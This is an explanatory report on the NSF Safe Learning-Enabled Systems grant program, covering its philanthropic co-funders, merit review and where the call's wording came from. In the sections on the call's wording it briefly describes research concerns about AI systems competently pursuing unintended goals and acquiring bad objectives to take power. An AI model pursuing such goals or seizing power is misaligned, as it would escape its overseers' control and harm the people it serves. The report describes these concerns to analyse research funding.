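# The NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Program and Its Philanthropic Funders

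## What the program was, who paid for it and who decided

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program (SLES) was a research grant competition that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in February 2023. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on research into the safety of systems that learn from data. It opened the competition with a solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which set out what researchers could propose, who could apply and how NSF would judge proposals. The solicitation defines a learning-enabled system as one with machine-learning components. A self-driving car that recognizes pedestrians with a trained model is an example.

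Two private organizations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, partnered with NSF on the program and paid for part of it. They were already putting large sums into work on the risks of advanced AI, and they had views about which research was worth doing. People disagree about how far those views shaped the research NSF supported, and settling the question requires knowing who paid and who had the power to decide.

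### The agency, the foundation and its adviser

NSF is an independent federal agency founded in 1950. It gives out grants rather than running its own laboratories, and it provides about a quarter of federal funding for basic research at academic institutions. It receives about 55,000 proposals in a typical year and funds about 11,000. SLES was tiny by comparison, with about eighteen planned awards. Three divisions of NSF's computer science directorate ran the program, with four program officers as contacts: Jie Yang, Anindya Banerjee, David Corman and Pavithra Prabhakar. A program officer is the NSF scientist who chooses the outside reviewers for a proposal, weighs their reviews and recommends whether to fund it.

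Good Ventures is the charitable foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. It held $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings. The foundation reported no employees for the year to June 2023 in its *Form 990-PF*, the annual tax return for US private foundations. Its four officers and directors each worked about an hour a week, unpaid.

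Open Philanthropy's staff study causes and recommend grants, which Good Ventures then pays for. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it had started to advise more donors. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, and donors other than Good Ventures supplied a little over $100 million in 2024. Good Ventures was still by far Open Philanthropy's main source of funds when NSF posted the SLES call.

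The two private partners were close to being one. Tuna and Moskovitz co-founded both the foundation and the advisory organization, and Tuna now chairs both. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford PACS, a center on philanthropy, Tuna said the couple chose to work with GiveWell instead of hiring their own foundation staff. She said they have funded AI safety since 2015, but for most of that time she focused on global health, and on AI the couple relied on the judgment of colleagues closer to the subject. If that is right, NSF's preferences should be compared with those of Open Philanthropy's AI grantmakers more than with those of the donors.

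### What NSF offered

NSF posted the call on February 27, 2023. People who worry about advanced AI learned of it through LessWrong, an online forum where many of them write. According to the announcement there, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, the call came "after a year of negotiation", which would put the first talks in early 2022. The post does not specify who negotiated with whom.

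The program had two application deadlines, May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024. NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024 and expected to make about nine awards a year. It offered grants in two sizes.

| Project class | Total budget | Maximum length | Maximum awards per deadline | Maximum cost per deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | up to $800,000 | 3 years | 5 | $4 million |
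| Synergy | $800,001 to $1,500,000 | 4 years | 4 | $6 million |

The products in the last column add up to exactly $10 million, which means NSF had budgeted for every winner to ask for the maximum. When winners ask for less, NSF can fund more of them. In the first round it supported eleven projects with $10.9 million, or about $1 million each.

NSF accepted proposals from accredited US colleges and universities and from US nonprofits such as independent research laboratories and professional societies. Companies and foreign universities could not apply. A researcher could take part in only one proposal per deadline, even as a consultant, and could hold a leading role in no more than two awards over the life of the program.

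These conditions are routine for a federal science agency, but they make SLES different from Open Philanthropy's usual grantmaking. In the same year, Good Ventures funded AI alignment projects at the University of Toronto ($762,300) and work at the Technion in Israel on interpretability, which examines the internals of trained models, in this case large language models, to work out what they compute ($260,499). It also paid scholarships directly to individual students. None of these recipients could have applied to SLES in their positions at the time. The SLES projects would therefore have differed somewhat from Open Philanthropy's own even if NSF's reviewers had shared all of Open Philanthropy's opinions.

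### The $5 million

Open Philanthropy advises on grants that others pay for. It recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program and said that NSF would "regrant the funds" to foundational research projects. It listed the grant under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence, one of its focus areas.

The donor was almost certainly Good Ventures. In its return for July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2023, the foundation reported that it had paid NSF $2.5 million during the year and approved another $2.5 million for future payment, for a total of exactly $5 million. It gave the purpose as "general support" and did not mention SLES, so the link is inferred from the recipient, amount and timing, which match very well.

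Good Ventures reported no other gift to NSF that year, paid or promised. This clears up a possible misreading of the call, where the logos of both philanthropies sit on the first page and the acknowledgment that NSF suggests to award winners names both as sources of funds. A reader could easily suppose that there were two contributions. On the evidence of the return there was one, which Open Philanthropy recommended and Good Ventures paid. (A further gift that the foundation approved after June 2023 would fall outside this return.)

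The $5 million gift made up a quarter of the planned $20 million if it was included in that total. NSF gave no breakdown in the call, but the LessWrong announcement suggests the gift was included, since it describes Open Philanthropy as funding "a portion" of the call. NSF would then have contributed the other $15 million. The gift was enough to pay for six full-size Foundation projects or three full-size Synergy projects.

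Nobody can identify which projects those were, though, because NSF pooled the money and did not reserve any awards for the private share. It required all winners to acknowledge the partners' support alongside its own in their reports and publications, and its sample wording describes the work as "supported in part" by the philanthropies' funds. A researcher's acknowledgment of Open Philanthropy is therefore no evidence of additionality, meaning that the research would not have happened without the contribution.

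The $2.5 million that Good Ventures paid to NSF was less than one percent of the $321 million in grants it paid that year. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received $9.2 million from the foundation over the same twelve months, in two grants for general support. Good Ventures also funded another federal agency, paying $9 million to the US Agency for International Development for its Development Innovation Ventures program and approving another $36 million for later.

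### How NSF chose

NSF selects proposals through a procedure it calls merit review, in which outside experts rate the proposals and NSF staff decide. The procedure NSF laid out for SLES gives staff more discretion than they would have if they only tallied the experts' ratings.

NSF first checked that each proposal had four required labeled sections, and would return it without review if any were missing. A program officer then read the remaining proposals and picked outside experts to review them, usually three to ten for each proposal. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people they preferred to avoid, but the program officer did not have to follow these requests. NSF allowed for reviewers to write their assessments alone or to discuss a batch of proposals as a panel.

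Reviewers used two sets of criteria. The first set applies to every NSF proposal and has two parts. Intellectual merit is a project's potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts is its potential to benefit society, which for NSF includes training students from underrepresented groups, public understanding of science and national security. A proposal must meet both criteria. In judging each, reviewers also consider how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound, and whether the team has the skills and resources to carry it out.

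NSF then added four criteria for SLES alone, which match the four required sections:

- *Components*: which parts of the system learn, and why those parts suit it.
- *Rationale*: what safety means for the system as a whole, in plain language, and why it is critical.
- *Safety plan*: the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and techniques for establishing how far the safety properties hold.
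- *Validation*: how the team would test those techniques, in simulation and on working systems.

The six criteria do not include how much a project would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI, although Open Philanthropy filed its grant under roughly that heading. An applicant could argue under broader impacts that a project would reduce this risk, and a reviewer could give that argument weight, but NSF did not require either to consider it. A team with a careful plan for a safer power grid could do very well on all six criteria without taking any view about more capable future AI systems.

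Each reviewer or panel gave a summary rating with written comments. An NSF program officer considered the reviewers' advice along with other "appropriate factors" and recommended an award or a rejection to the division director, who acted on the recommendation. NSF aimed to give applicants an answer within six months of the deadline. A favorable answer did not commit any money, because another office first had to examine the business and policy side, and only a grants and agreements officer could legally bind NSF to pay.

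The program officer's judgment therefore counted heavily twice, first in choosing the reviewers and then in turning their advice into a recommendation. An officer who invites specialists in robot control will get different expert opinions from one who invites people who study language models. The procedure also doesn't require the officer to recommend proposals in order of their ratings. So if the SLES projects look different from Open Philanthropy's, either the preferences of academic reviewers or the program officers' choices could help explain the difference.

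Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart because NSF treats reviews as confidential. It sends applicants an explanation of the decision and the comments on their own proposals, without the reviewers' names. The public sees only who won, not the reviews or a list of who applied.

### What the philanthropies could and could not do

NSF said in the call that it would run the peer review and make the award decisions. The philanthropies would "only observe the review process" and have access to information about proposals and reviews, such as reviews without their authors' names and panels' summaries of their discussions. Once the projects were under way, NSF would also share information from the annual and final reports that researchers must file, which cover accomplishments, participants and publications.

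NSF barred employees of the two philanthropies from taking any part in a proposal, including through unpaid collaboration or letters of support. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker therefore could not use a letter in an application to tell a panel that the funder would like to see the project.

These terms are fairly strict as written, because a funder that usually picks its own grantees gave up that choice. They still have some weaknesses.

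NSF did not explain whether "observe" meant reading files afterward or sitting in on panel meetings. If observers sat in on meetings, leaving names off the written reviews would protect reviewers less than it seems, because the observers would see who was in the room. Reviewers might also speak a little differently if they knew a large funder of their field was listening. There is no evidence that this happened in SLES, and the call does not make clear whether it could have.

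The ban on participation covered only the funders' employees, which in practice meant Open Philanthropy's staff, because Good Ventures had no employees. Researchers with Open Philanthropy grants could still apply, and they could serve as reviewers if a program officer invited them. NSF takes care to exclude reviewers with conflicts of interest, but it described these as conflicts with the proposal under review, and a reviewer can be funded by a program's private partner without having any stake in a given proposal. A stricter rule would have been hard to adopt. Open Philanthropy supported a good share of the academics who worked on AI safety in the narrow sense, and excluding them all would have deprived the program of some of its best-informed applicants and reviewers.

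The payment schedule is a weaker ground for suspicion. Good Ventures split its contribution into two equal payments, which looks like ordinary bookkeeping for a program with two yearly budgets. At the end of June 2023, five weeks after the first deadline and more than six months before the second, it had not yet paid the second half. A donor in that position could in principle threaten to withhold the rest if it disliked the first round of winners, but Good Ventures had already approved the second payment and reported no condition on it.

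### Where influence could enter

The rest of this report examines whether NSF's academic review produced a different set of safety projects from the one Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures would have chosen, or whether their money had already steered the call toward research they favored. Both could be partly true, since a funder might shape the call and still be surprised by what reviewers pick. The philanthropies' position was different during the writing of the call, the choice of projects and the period after the awards, so it helps to consider these stages separately.

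The rules are clearest about the choice of projects, which they left to NSF. A claim that the philanthropies made that choice for NSF would need evidence that the rules were broken.

There are no published rules for how the call was written. NSF said the program "builds on the joint goals" of the three organizations, and if the LessWrong announcement is right about the year of negotiation, the partners had plenty of time to discuss what the call should contain. A funder without a vote could have had the most effect at this stage, because reviewers can choose only among the proposals submitted, and people write proposals to fit the call. The call also set the four special criteria, so whoever helped word them had some influence over the panels without attending one.

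NSF gave the philanthropies no written authority over the projects after the awards, but they could read the researchers' reports and had access to the proposals. NSF did not limit that access to the winning proposals, so the philanthropies may well have seen the rejected ones too. Open Philanthropy could use this information to identify promising teams and recommend grants to them directly, without a panel. Any such influence would appear in Open Philanthropy's later grants, not in the list of SLES awards.

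## Three readings of the program

The same facts about SLES can be read in three ways. On the first reading, *independent selection*, NSF ran the review and chose the projects, so academics outside the philanthropies' circle judged what counts as good safety research. On the second, *agenda-setting*, whoever helps choose the topic largely determines what gets funded before any reviewer opens a proposal. On the third, *absorption*, academics took the money for work they were already doing and called it safety.

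Nobody seems to have argued any of these readings in full about SLES. Anyone who wants the strongest version of each has to piece it together from NSF's documents, interviews with officials, a nonprofit's newsletter and two older disputes about other NSF programs. The readings can also overlap. For instance, donors could have chosen the topic, and academics could then have proposed whatever research they already had on hand.

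### Independent selection

NSF officials came closest to holding this view. When NSF announced the first eleven awards, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, spoke of "NSF's commitment" to studying how to guarantee the safety of AI systems. He did not mention the donors in his statement. This is weak evidence, since an agency head would be unlikely to use a press release to credit someone else with a program's direction.

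Michael Littman directed the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, one of the three divisions that ran SLES. He told Federal News Network that NSF had challenged researchers to build software that stays safe as it keeps learning, and that "some really fantastic proposals" seemed to have come in. On this reading, NSF poses a hard question and academics work out what an answer would look like.

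His idea of safety was also quite different from the one behind worries about advanced AI. In GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, he compared software with civil engineering, where engineers have learned from a long history of failed projects how to build without harming anyone, and he wanted to bring that culture into software. The main example in his Federal News Network interview was facial recognition, where 120 faces evenly spread across skin tones make better training data than 10,000 white faces.

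*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter by Campos and Schiff, covers the donors and organizations that try to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. It lists a lack of feedback among the movement's unusual difficulties. Some of the movement's concerns may only come true in the future, so it has little evidence of whether its strategies work. Engineers can learn from a collapsed bridge, but the movement has no comparable failure to study, so an official who thinks about safety in terms of bridges probably didn't get the idea from Open Philanthropy.

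Littman seems to have been outside the donors' circle in other ways too. He came to NSF from Brown University on a three-year rotation, after about three decades of AI research. *Man + Machine* (Baek 2025), a profile in Brown's alumni magazine, mentions nothing that places him among the donors' advisers or grantees. It reports that he decorated his new office with an AI-generated picture of a globe made of paper clips, as a joke about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips kills everyone and uses up the Earth for material. The joke is weak evidence of distance from the donors, since Littman explained the argument accurately and people do joke about things they take seriously.

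Littman also defended variety in research, saying in FedScoop's *Q&A* that NSF had made sure not to "just swing the spotlight at language models." He said it was still supporting approaches based on explicit knowledge and logic because he expected the eventual answer to combine them with machine learning. The reporter described NSF's partners on AI safety as affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. If Littman's preference for variety carried over to SLES, reviewers from several research traditions would have helped decide what those partners' money supported.

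People inside AI safety have reasons to want that. Campos and Schiff describe a movement with close ties to its major donors and a strong shared culture, which critics have called a "near-monoculture". They also report the criticism that only a minority of the people at two founding institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, had backgrounds in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem avoided academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths. A panel of computer scientists from outside that culture might catch mistakes its members share and recognize good work by people who don't read the movement's forums.

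However, all of this concerns the choice among proposals. Littman started at NSF in July 2022, some months after talks about the program seem to have begun, and none of these interviews covers how NSF chose the topic.

### Agenda-setting

NSF had faced a similar objection before. In 2019 it invited proposals for a program on fairness in AI, partly funded by Amazon. Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, wrote in *Nature* to criticize the technology industry's influence over such research. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), he wrote that companies must not keep the power they had gained "to frame research" on how their systems affect society.

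AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reports NSF's reply that Amazon would play no role in selecting proposals and that the program would support fundamental research with open results. Those protections were real, but they addressed a narrower complaint than Benkler's. A sponsor can frame research without seeing a proposal, by helping to decide which subjects get a program.

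SLES looks better than the Amazon program in some respects and worse in others. Amazon sells AI services and had a commercial interest in what counts as fair, while Good Ventures is a charitable foundation. NSF let Amazon's researchers advise funded projects if the team agreed, but barred the philanthropies' staff from taking any part in an SLES proposal. However, NSF gave Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures access to SLES proposals and reviews, whereas it told the fairness researchers not to give Amazon anything they did not intend to share widely.

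Benkler wrote before SLES existed, but his argument applies to it too. The LessWrong announcement of February 2023 reported a year of negotiation and included thanks to Open Philanthropy for support that was "essential to creating this opportunity". If that is accurate, the program would not have existed without the donors, which gave them leverage over what it covered, whether or not they used it.

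The announcement did not name the negotiators. The best evidence on who took part is *AISN #28* (2023), a year-end newsletter in which the Center for AI Safety said it had "helped initiate and advise" NSF's $20 million fund. The center, a nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, is a grantee of Good Ventures, which co-funded the program.

That evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The newsletter ends with an appeal for donations, which gives its writers a reason to describe the Center's role generously. "Advise" could also mean anything from drafting paragraphs to making a few phone calls. Nor does a grantee necessarily share its funder's ideas. Good Ventures gave the Center general support, and the Center may have approached NSF on its own initiative.

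Outside help in designing a program is normal at NSF, and the agency now encourages it. *Building Collaborations for Impact* (2026), an NSF-funded report from the Federation of American Scientists, covers a September 2025 summit of NSF officials and 32 leaders from 27 philanthropic organizations. The report recommends "co-design", in which the two sides work out shared objectives instead of waiting for each other's proposals. One panel reviewed the history of a wildfire research program that NSF ran with the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. The partners had talked repeatedly and reached an informal understanding before they signed anything. They also shared the review process, going further than SLES did.

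The summit was more than two years after the SLES call, so it is only indirect evidence about the SLES talks. But given how NSF and its partners describe their usual practice, a donor that spent a year negotiating would probably not have left the topic entirely to the agency.

Outsiders can even set an NSF topic without paying for it. *Action* (Murphy, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, an NSF-funded researcher, explaining how. NSF had asked the public which topics its Convergence Accelerator, a separate program from SLES, should fund in 2023. According to Dori-Hacohen, a large group of grantees had coordinated their answers to an earlier request of this kind, which led NSF to choose disinformation as one of its two topics for 2021. That brought $9 million in federal funding, including money for her own research.

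She wanted AI safety researchers to try the same thing before the February 28, 2022, deadline. She thought even a failed attempt might shift the views of NSF's program managers, who have "incredible influence on the field". This is an insider's approving account of agenda-setting. The campaign began at about the time the SLES talks apparently did, but there is no sign that one led to the other.

Academic critics of AI safety describe a similar process on a larger scale, though SLES is not their subject. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, argues that several overlapping communities now form a single "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members spread their ideas through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A prize competition works much like an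 NSF call, since both offer money for work on a stated problem and draw in people who had not thought about it before.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf make a broader claim in their introduction to a special issue of the same journal. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix 2024) quotes them as arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. If they are right, the independence of NSF's selection is also in doubt, because NSF draws many of its reviewers from the people who write those publications. But their claim is about the whole discipline, so it gives no particular reason to think that SLES reviewers were less free than those on any other computer science panel.

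There is also evidence against a strong version of agenda-setting. The LessWrong announcement, written by a supporter of the program, described the call as broad in the way NSF's calls commonly are. Murphy noticed that a 2019 federal plan for AI research already discussed misspecified goals, transparency, long-term safety and the alignment of AI with human values. NSF staff could have wanted a safety program for their own reasons and been glad of $5 million toward it. Open Philanthropy described the research it was supporting as a search for ways to "guarantee the safety" of machine learning systems, and Panchanathan and Littman also spoke of guarantees, but the shared wording doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

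### Absorption

The clearest statement of this worry came thirteen months before SLES, when people who already cared about AI risk replied to Murphy's post with doubts that NSF should get involved.

Supporters of the campaign hoped for legitimacy and new talent. Dori-Hacohen expected a safety topic to lead more researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps move their work toward it, and expected this effect to outlast the grants. Others thought an NSF grant would serve as a credential and make the research more persuasive to policymakers.

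A commenter who posts as Larks replied that the field did not lack money, since at least four major groups of effective altruist funders were already looking for ways to spend faster and the pool of good applicants was extremely small. Larks added that NSF grants took a long time to apply for and more than six months to evaluate, so many of the best safety researchers might prefer the existing funders. That would leave NSF's money for "existing academics in related fields" who could reframe their research as safety. The reviewers might have prestigious qualifications but no deep understanding of the problem. Larks agreed that NSF could raise the field's prestige but feared that it would also dilute the field. Other forum users agreed with the comment, which scored 27 points to the original post's 20.

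Murphy thought that wasting some money was acceptable if it produced more good research, and that the glut of funding might not last. Larks replied that NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year, while the program came to only $12.5 million. Even if campaigners persuaded NSF to put 2 percent of its budget into AI safety, Larks argued, that would be $170 million, which existing funders could cover themselves if there were enough good proposals. Murphy's caution looks better in hindsight, because the FTX Future Fund, a large new source of money for this kind of work, dissolved later that year after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

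Habryka, another commenter, thought NSF's involvement would probably do more harm than good. Habryka had talked to several people in effective altruism and AI alignment who had accepted government funding, and believed all of them had regretted it because it distorted their research. Habryka also thought that funders like NSF had derailed other fields, such as nanotechnology, and worried that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI could speed up a race to build it. Habryka described these comments as rough notes, and the regrets are reported secondhand.

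Other participants described a less dramatic failure, in which much of the money might go to pointless projects, or academics might settle early on whatever ideas were dominant and be slow to adopt better ones. One participant thought the chance of something like the second outcome was at least 6 percent.

To meet these concerns, Murphy suggested that the campaigners might persuade NSF to fund only interpretability research. Most alignment researchers seemed to agree that it was useful, and concrete empirical work might leave less room for people to drift off the subject. Preventing absorption this way requires more agenda-setting, because a funder who wants to stop academics from relabeling old work has to specify the new work tightly, and so decides more of what they study. SLES was much less restrictive than Murphy's proposal, which makes the agenda-setting reading a little less plausible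 and the absorption reading a little more so.

Larks's prediction applies fairly well to SLES. NSF already supported many AI researchers. In fiscal year 2023 it spent more than $800 million on AI-related activities, according to GovCIO Media, and funded about 500 new AI projects. The $10 million a year for SLES was a little over one percent of that spending. Littman's division also had standing programs on related subjects, including Robust Intelligence, which covers the power and limits of core AI algorithms. To apply, a robotics researcher with a suitable project under way might have needed to do little more than write the four required sections and begin the title with "SLES:".

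The size of the call supports the same conclusion. One reader of the LessWrong announcement compared the $20 million with an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. Larks believed that this small field already had trouble finding good applicants. If Larks was right, a call this large was bound to attract many people from outside the field.

But Dori-Hacohen wanted newcomers. Whether their arrival amounts to absorption depends on whether the money changed what they worked on and on whose idea of safety one uses. Larks measured proposals against "the thing we care about", meaning the forum's concern with advanced AI. An engineer who has spent ten years proving that a controller will not crash a vehicle could fairly reply that this work was always safety research and that nobody relabeled it.

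### The facts that would separate them

It would help to know who supplied the wording of the call. It becomes much more plausible that the donors set the agenda if the call's distinctive phrases match earlier writing by their advisers or grantees. If the text resembles the calls for older NSF programs, the year of negotiation may have been mostly about money and rules.

The funded projects also provide evidence about which reading is right. Agenda-setting would be more likely if the projects resembled Open Philanthropy's own grants, and less likely if they were ordinary academic work on robotics and control. Such ordinary work would be expected under both independent selection and absorption, so it wouldn't help distinguish between those two.

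Crediting or blaming the reviewers for the awards would require knowing which proposals they had to choose from. If they turned down strong proposals of the sort Open Philanthropy liked, the awards reflect their judgment. If hardly anyone submitted such proposals, the reviewers had little chance to fund them and deserve neither credit nor blame.

It is also unclear how much of the research would have happened without the donors. The announcement's word "essential" refers to the program, which could have depended on the donors even if most of its projects did not. The same teams might have won grants from Robust Intelligence or another standing program.

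Finally, a different set of projects is valuable as insurance only if academic reviewers and Open Philanthropy tend to make different mistakes. If they share assumptions, advisers or funders, they may make the same ones, and could choose projects that look nothing alike but rely on the same error.

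## Where the wording of the call came from

In the first sentence of the call, NSF described AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings". Seventeen months earlier, the abstract of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had begun by describing machine-learning systems as "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities" and more and more often deployed, again in "high-stakes settings". The similarity is probably not a coincidence, because the claims come in the same order and in nearly the same words.

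The paper's lead author is Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety said it had advised on the program. That connection and the wording early in the call give the agenda-setting reading some support, but the later parts of the call resemble the paper less. Much of the rest, including nearly everything applicants had to supply, is closer to what US agencies had been writing for years about self-driving vehicles, drones and power grids.

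### Phrases from AI safety research

Hendrycks and his coauthors wrote their paper as a roadmap for research and divided the field into four problems. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events. Monitoring means noticing hazards, for instance by detecting strange inputs or finding hidden functions in a model. Alignment means building systems that pursue hard-to-specify human values. Systemic safety covers the wider setting in which people use AI, such as the security of the surrounding software.

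Two more passages in the call follow this paper closely. NSF objected that developers evaluate machine-learning systems "pointwise" on a fixed test set, and that such "static coverage" gives only limited assurance. Pointwise evaluation checks one example at a time, so a model that passes on 10,000 test images has not been checked on the cases in between. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the same objection, also using "pointwise" and "coverage". NSF then wrote that safety takes more than improving "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability". Hendrycks and colleagues had called in their conclusion for looking beyond "accuracy, speed, and scalability".

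Somebody who worked on the call almost certainly had the paper, or text based on it, at hand. *ML Safety*, a website for researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has almost the same opening sentence, so the sentence seems to have been standard wording in this circle, and a drafter could have taken it from the website. But the other two passages come from the paper's introduction and conclusion, so the paper itself is the likelier source.

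The subjects overlap too. In the call's second sentence, NSF said that ensuring safety requires making systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for anomalous behavior. These are the paper's first two problems, in the same order. Hendrycks and colleagues also rated twelve research topics by importance, neglect and tractability, and gave only anomaly detection top marks for both importance and tractability. But the second half of their roadmap is nearly absent from the call. NSF did not ask for research on teaching models human values, using machine learning for cyber defense or improving forecasting for political leaders.

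Open Philanthropy had published its own agenda in October 2021, when it invited proposals on aligning deep learning systems, which are built from large neural networks. The staff who wrote the request worried that AI systems more capable than people might acquire bad objectives and take power, leaving humanity with little influence over the future. They wanted work in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback used in training, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest.

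Interpretability is the clearest overlap between the SLES call and Open Philanthropy's earlier request. NSF wrote that safety may require "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to find behavior that testing inputs and outputs alone would miss. Open Philanthropy had asked for a form of reverse-engineering too, in research that matches structures inside neural networks to algorithms people can understand, partly to discover unexpected failures. However, NSF introduced the idea with "in some instances", so a team could leave out interpretability and still be in scope.

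NSF's list of undesirable behaviors included "competently achieving unintended objectives" alongside crashes and prediction errors. The phrase resembles wording used by Open Philanthropy and by Hendrycks and colleagues. Open Philanthropy had warned of "competent misgeneralization", in which a system that behaved well in training keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination.

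Roboticists also knew about this problem. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes an agent that seems to have learned to reach a goal square on a grid but has actually learned to reach a green one. But the emphasis on competence is more typical of alignment researchers, who worry about capable systems that go wrong without breaking down.

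Little from the other three areas of Open Philanthropy's request appears in NSF's call. NSF did not mention human feedback, honesty, forecasting or AI systems seeking power. Open Philanthropy probably did not dictate the text, since it would likely have included more of its own priorities.

The call is closer to the Hendrycks paper than to Open Philanthropy's request, though the paper and the request have people in common. In *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, an index of the request's parts, abergal (2021) credits Jacob Steinhardt, a coauthor of the paper, with helping to write the part on measuring and forecasting risks. Hendrycks had fellowships from both Open Philanthropy and NSF when he wrote the paper. It is fair to associate the paper with the philanthropies' intellectual circle, but NSF also helped pay for it.

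### Phrases from research on autonomous machines

The program's name suggests that its wording came from the Pentagon. In August 2017, DARPA (2017), the US military's advanced research agency, announced Assured Autonomy, a program on guaranteeing the safety of "learning-enabled autonomous systems". DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page defines a learning-enabled cyber-physical system as one made up of one or more learning-enabled components. A cyber-physical system is a physical system controlled by computers, such as a vehicle or a power grid. NSF's definition of a learning-enabled system has the same structure but isn't limited to physical machines. Hendrycks and colleagues used the term "ML systems" instead.

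Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective applicants, used a car's brakes to explain the problem. Engineers can give assurance about electronic brakes that a driver operates, but not yet about automatic brakes that depend on a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns how the car responds. Driving the car until everyone feels confident isn't practical either. Neema cited a RAND estimate that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Neema also quoted the Defense Department, which wrote in a 2015 strategy report that testing every state and every range of inputs had become "an unachievable goal". NSF wrote in the SLES call that verifying safety guarantees for all possible inputs may be impossible.

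DARPA responded by spreading the work over the life of the system. Before deployment, researchers would use mathematical verification and simulations designed to provoke unexpected behavior. After deployment, monitors would run alongside the system and check whether its surroundings had drifted from its training data. Neema expected the designers to supply some of the assumptions the monitors would check. The call's interest in watching for hazards "including during deployment" fits this program as well as the Hendrycks paper.

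All this evidence would go into an assurance case, a chain of reasoning that connects a safety claim to the evidence for it. NSF's definition of success for SLES is very close to this, although NSF did not use the term. Under that definition, developers should be able to explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and then support the explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets precise specifications.

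NSF could also draw on its own earlier calls. In its 2014 call, *Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)*, NSF sought "end-to-end assurances", attention to "explicit and implicit assumptions" and certification based on evidence. It wanted systems that people could depend on "with high confidence", and it had a class of grants called Synergy projects. For the 2017 edition, NSF revised the text to emphasize rapid verification for autonomous systems. By the 2021 edition, NSF was asking what high confidence and verification mean for autonomous systems "that learn from their experiences", and SLES resembles a program built around that question.

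The calls resemble each other because they shared at least one contact. David Corman, one of the four NSF contacts for SLES, was the first contact named in both the 2014 and 2021 calls, so he is unlikely to have learned the phrase "end-to-end" from Open Philanthropy.

Another NSF program, Formal Methods in the Field, had already combined machine learning with formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a precise specification. In the program's 2020 call, NSF named machine learning as a field that would benefit, and it kept the subject as a priority in *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* (2022), posted seven months before the SLES call. The SLES list of suitable techniques includes program analysis, semantics, synthesis and verification, and could have come directly from the formal methods community.

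### The comparison

Shared ideas are weak evidence of borrowing here, because researchers in the two fields had been reading each other's work. An unusual phrase, or several ordinary ones in the same order, is better evidence. Ellis and colleagues, one of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, warned that accuracy on a test set leads to overconfidence because it assumes that future data will look like past data. They also reviewed the AI safety literature and remarked that it focused more on agents in artificial environments than on physical robots.

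| Element of the SLES call | AI safety writing | Research on autonomous machines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing size, new capabilities, high-stakes use | Nearly the same sentence in Hendrycks and colleagues | No close match | Distinctive of AI safety |
| "Pointwise" testing and limited "coverage" | Both words in Hendrycks and colleagues | Neema wanted better test coverage | Wording distinctive, complaint common |
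| Extreme events and tail risks | A main topic for Hendrycks and colleagues | NSF in 2014 warned of small faults growing into blackouts | Leans toward AI safety |
| "Unknown unknowns" | One of five hazards in Hendrycks and colleagues | Neema wrote of "unanticipated behaviors" | Common speech |
| Monitoring for anomalies | A main topic for Hendrycks and colleagues | Monitors during operation in Neema | Common to both |
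| Reverse-engineering a model's internal logic | Interpretability in Open Philanthropy's request | Ellis and colleagues mentioned interpretability in passing | Distinctive of AI safety |
| "Competently achieving unintended objectives" | "Competent misgeneralization" in Open Philanthropy's request | An agent with the wrong goal in Ellis and colleagues | Phrase distinctive, idea common |
| "Learning-enabled" | "ML systems" or "deep learning systems" | DARPA's term | Distinctive of autonomy research |
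| End-to-end safety property | No close match | "End-to-end assurances" in NSF's 2014 call | Distinctive of autonomy research |
| Stated environmental assumptions | No close match | NSF in 2014 and Neema | Distinctive of autonomy research |
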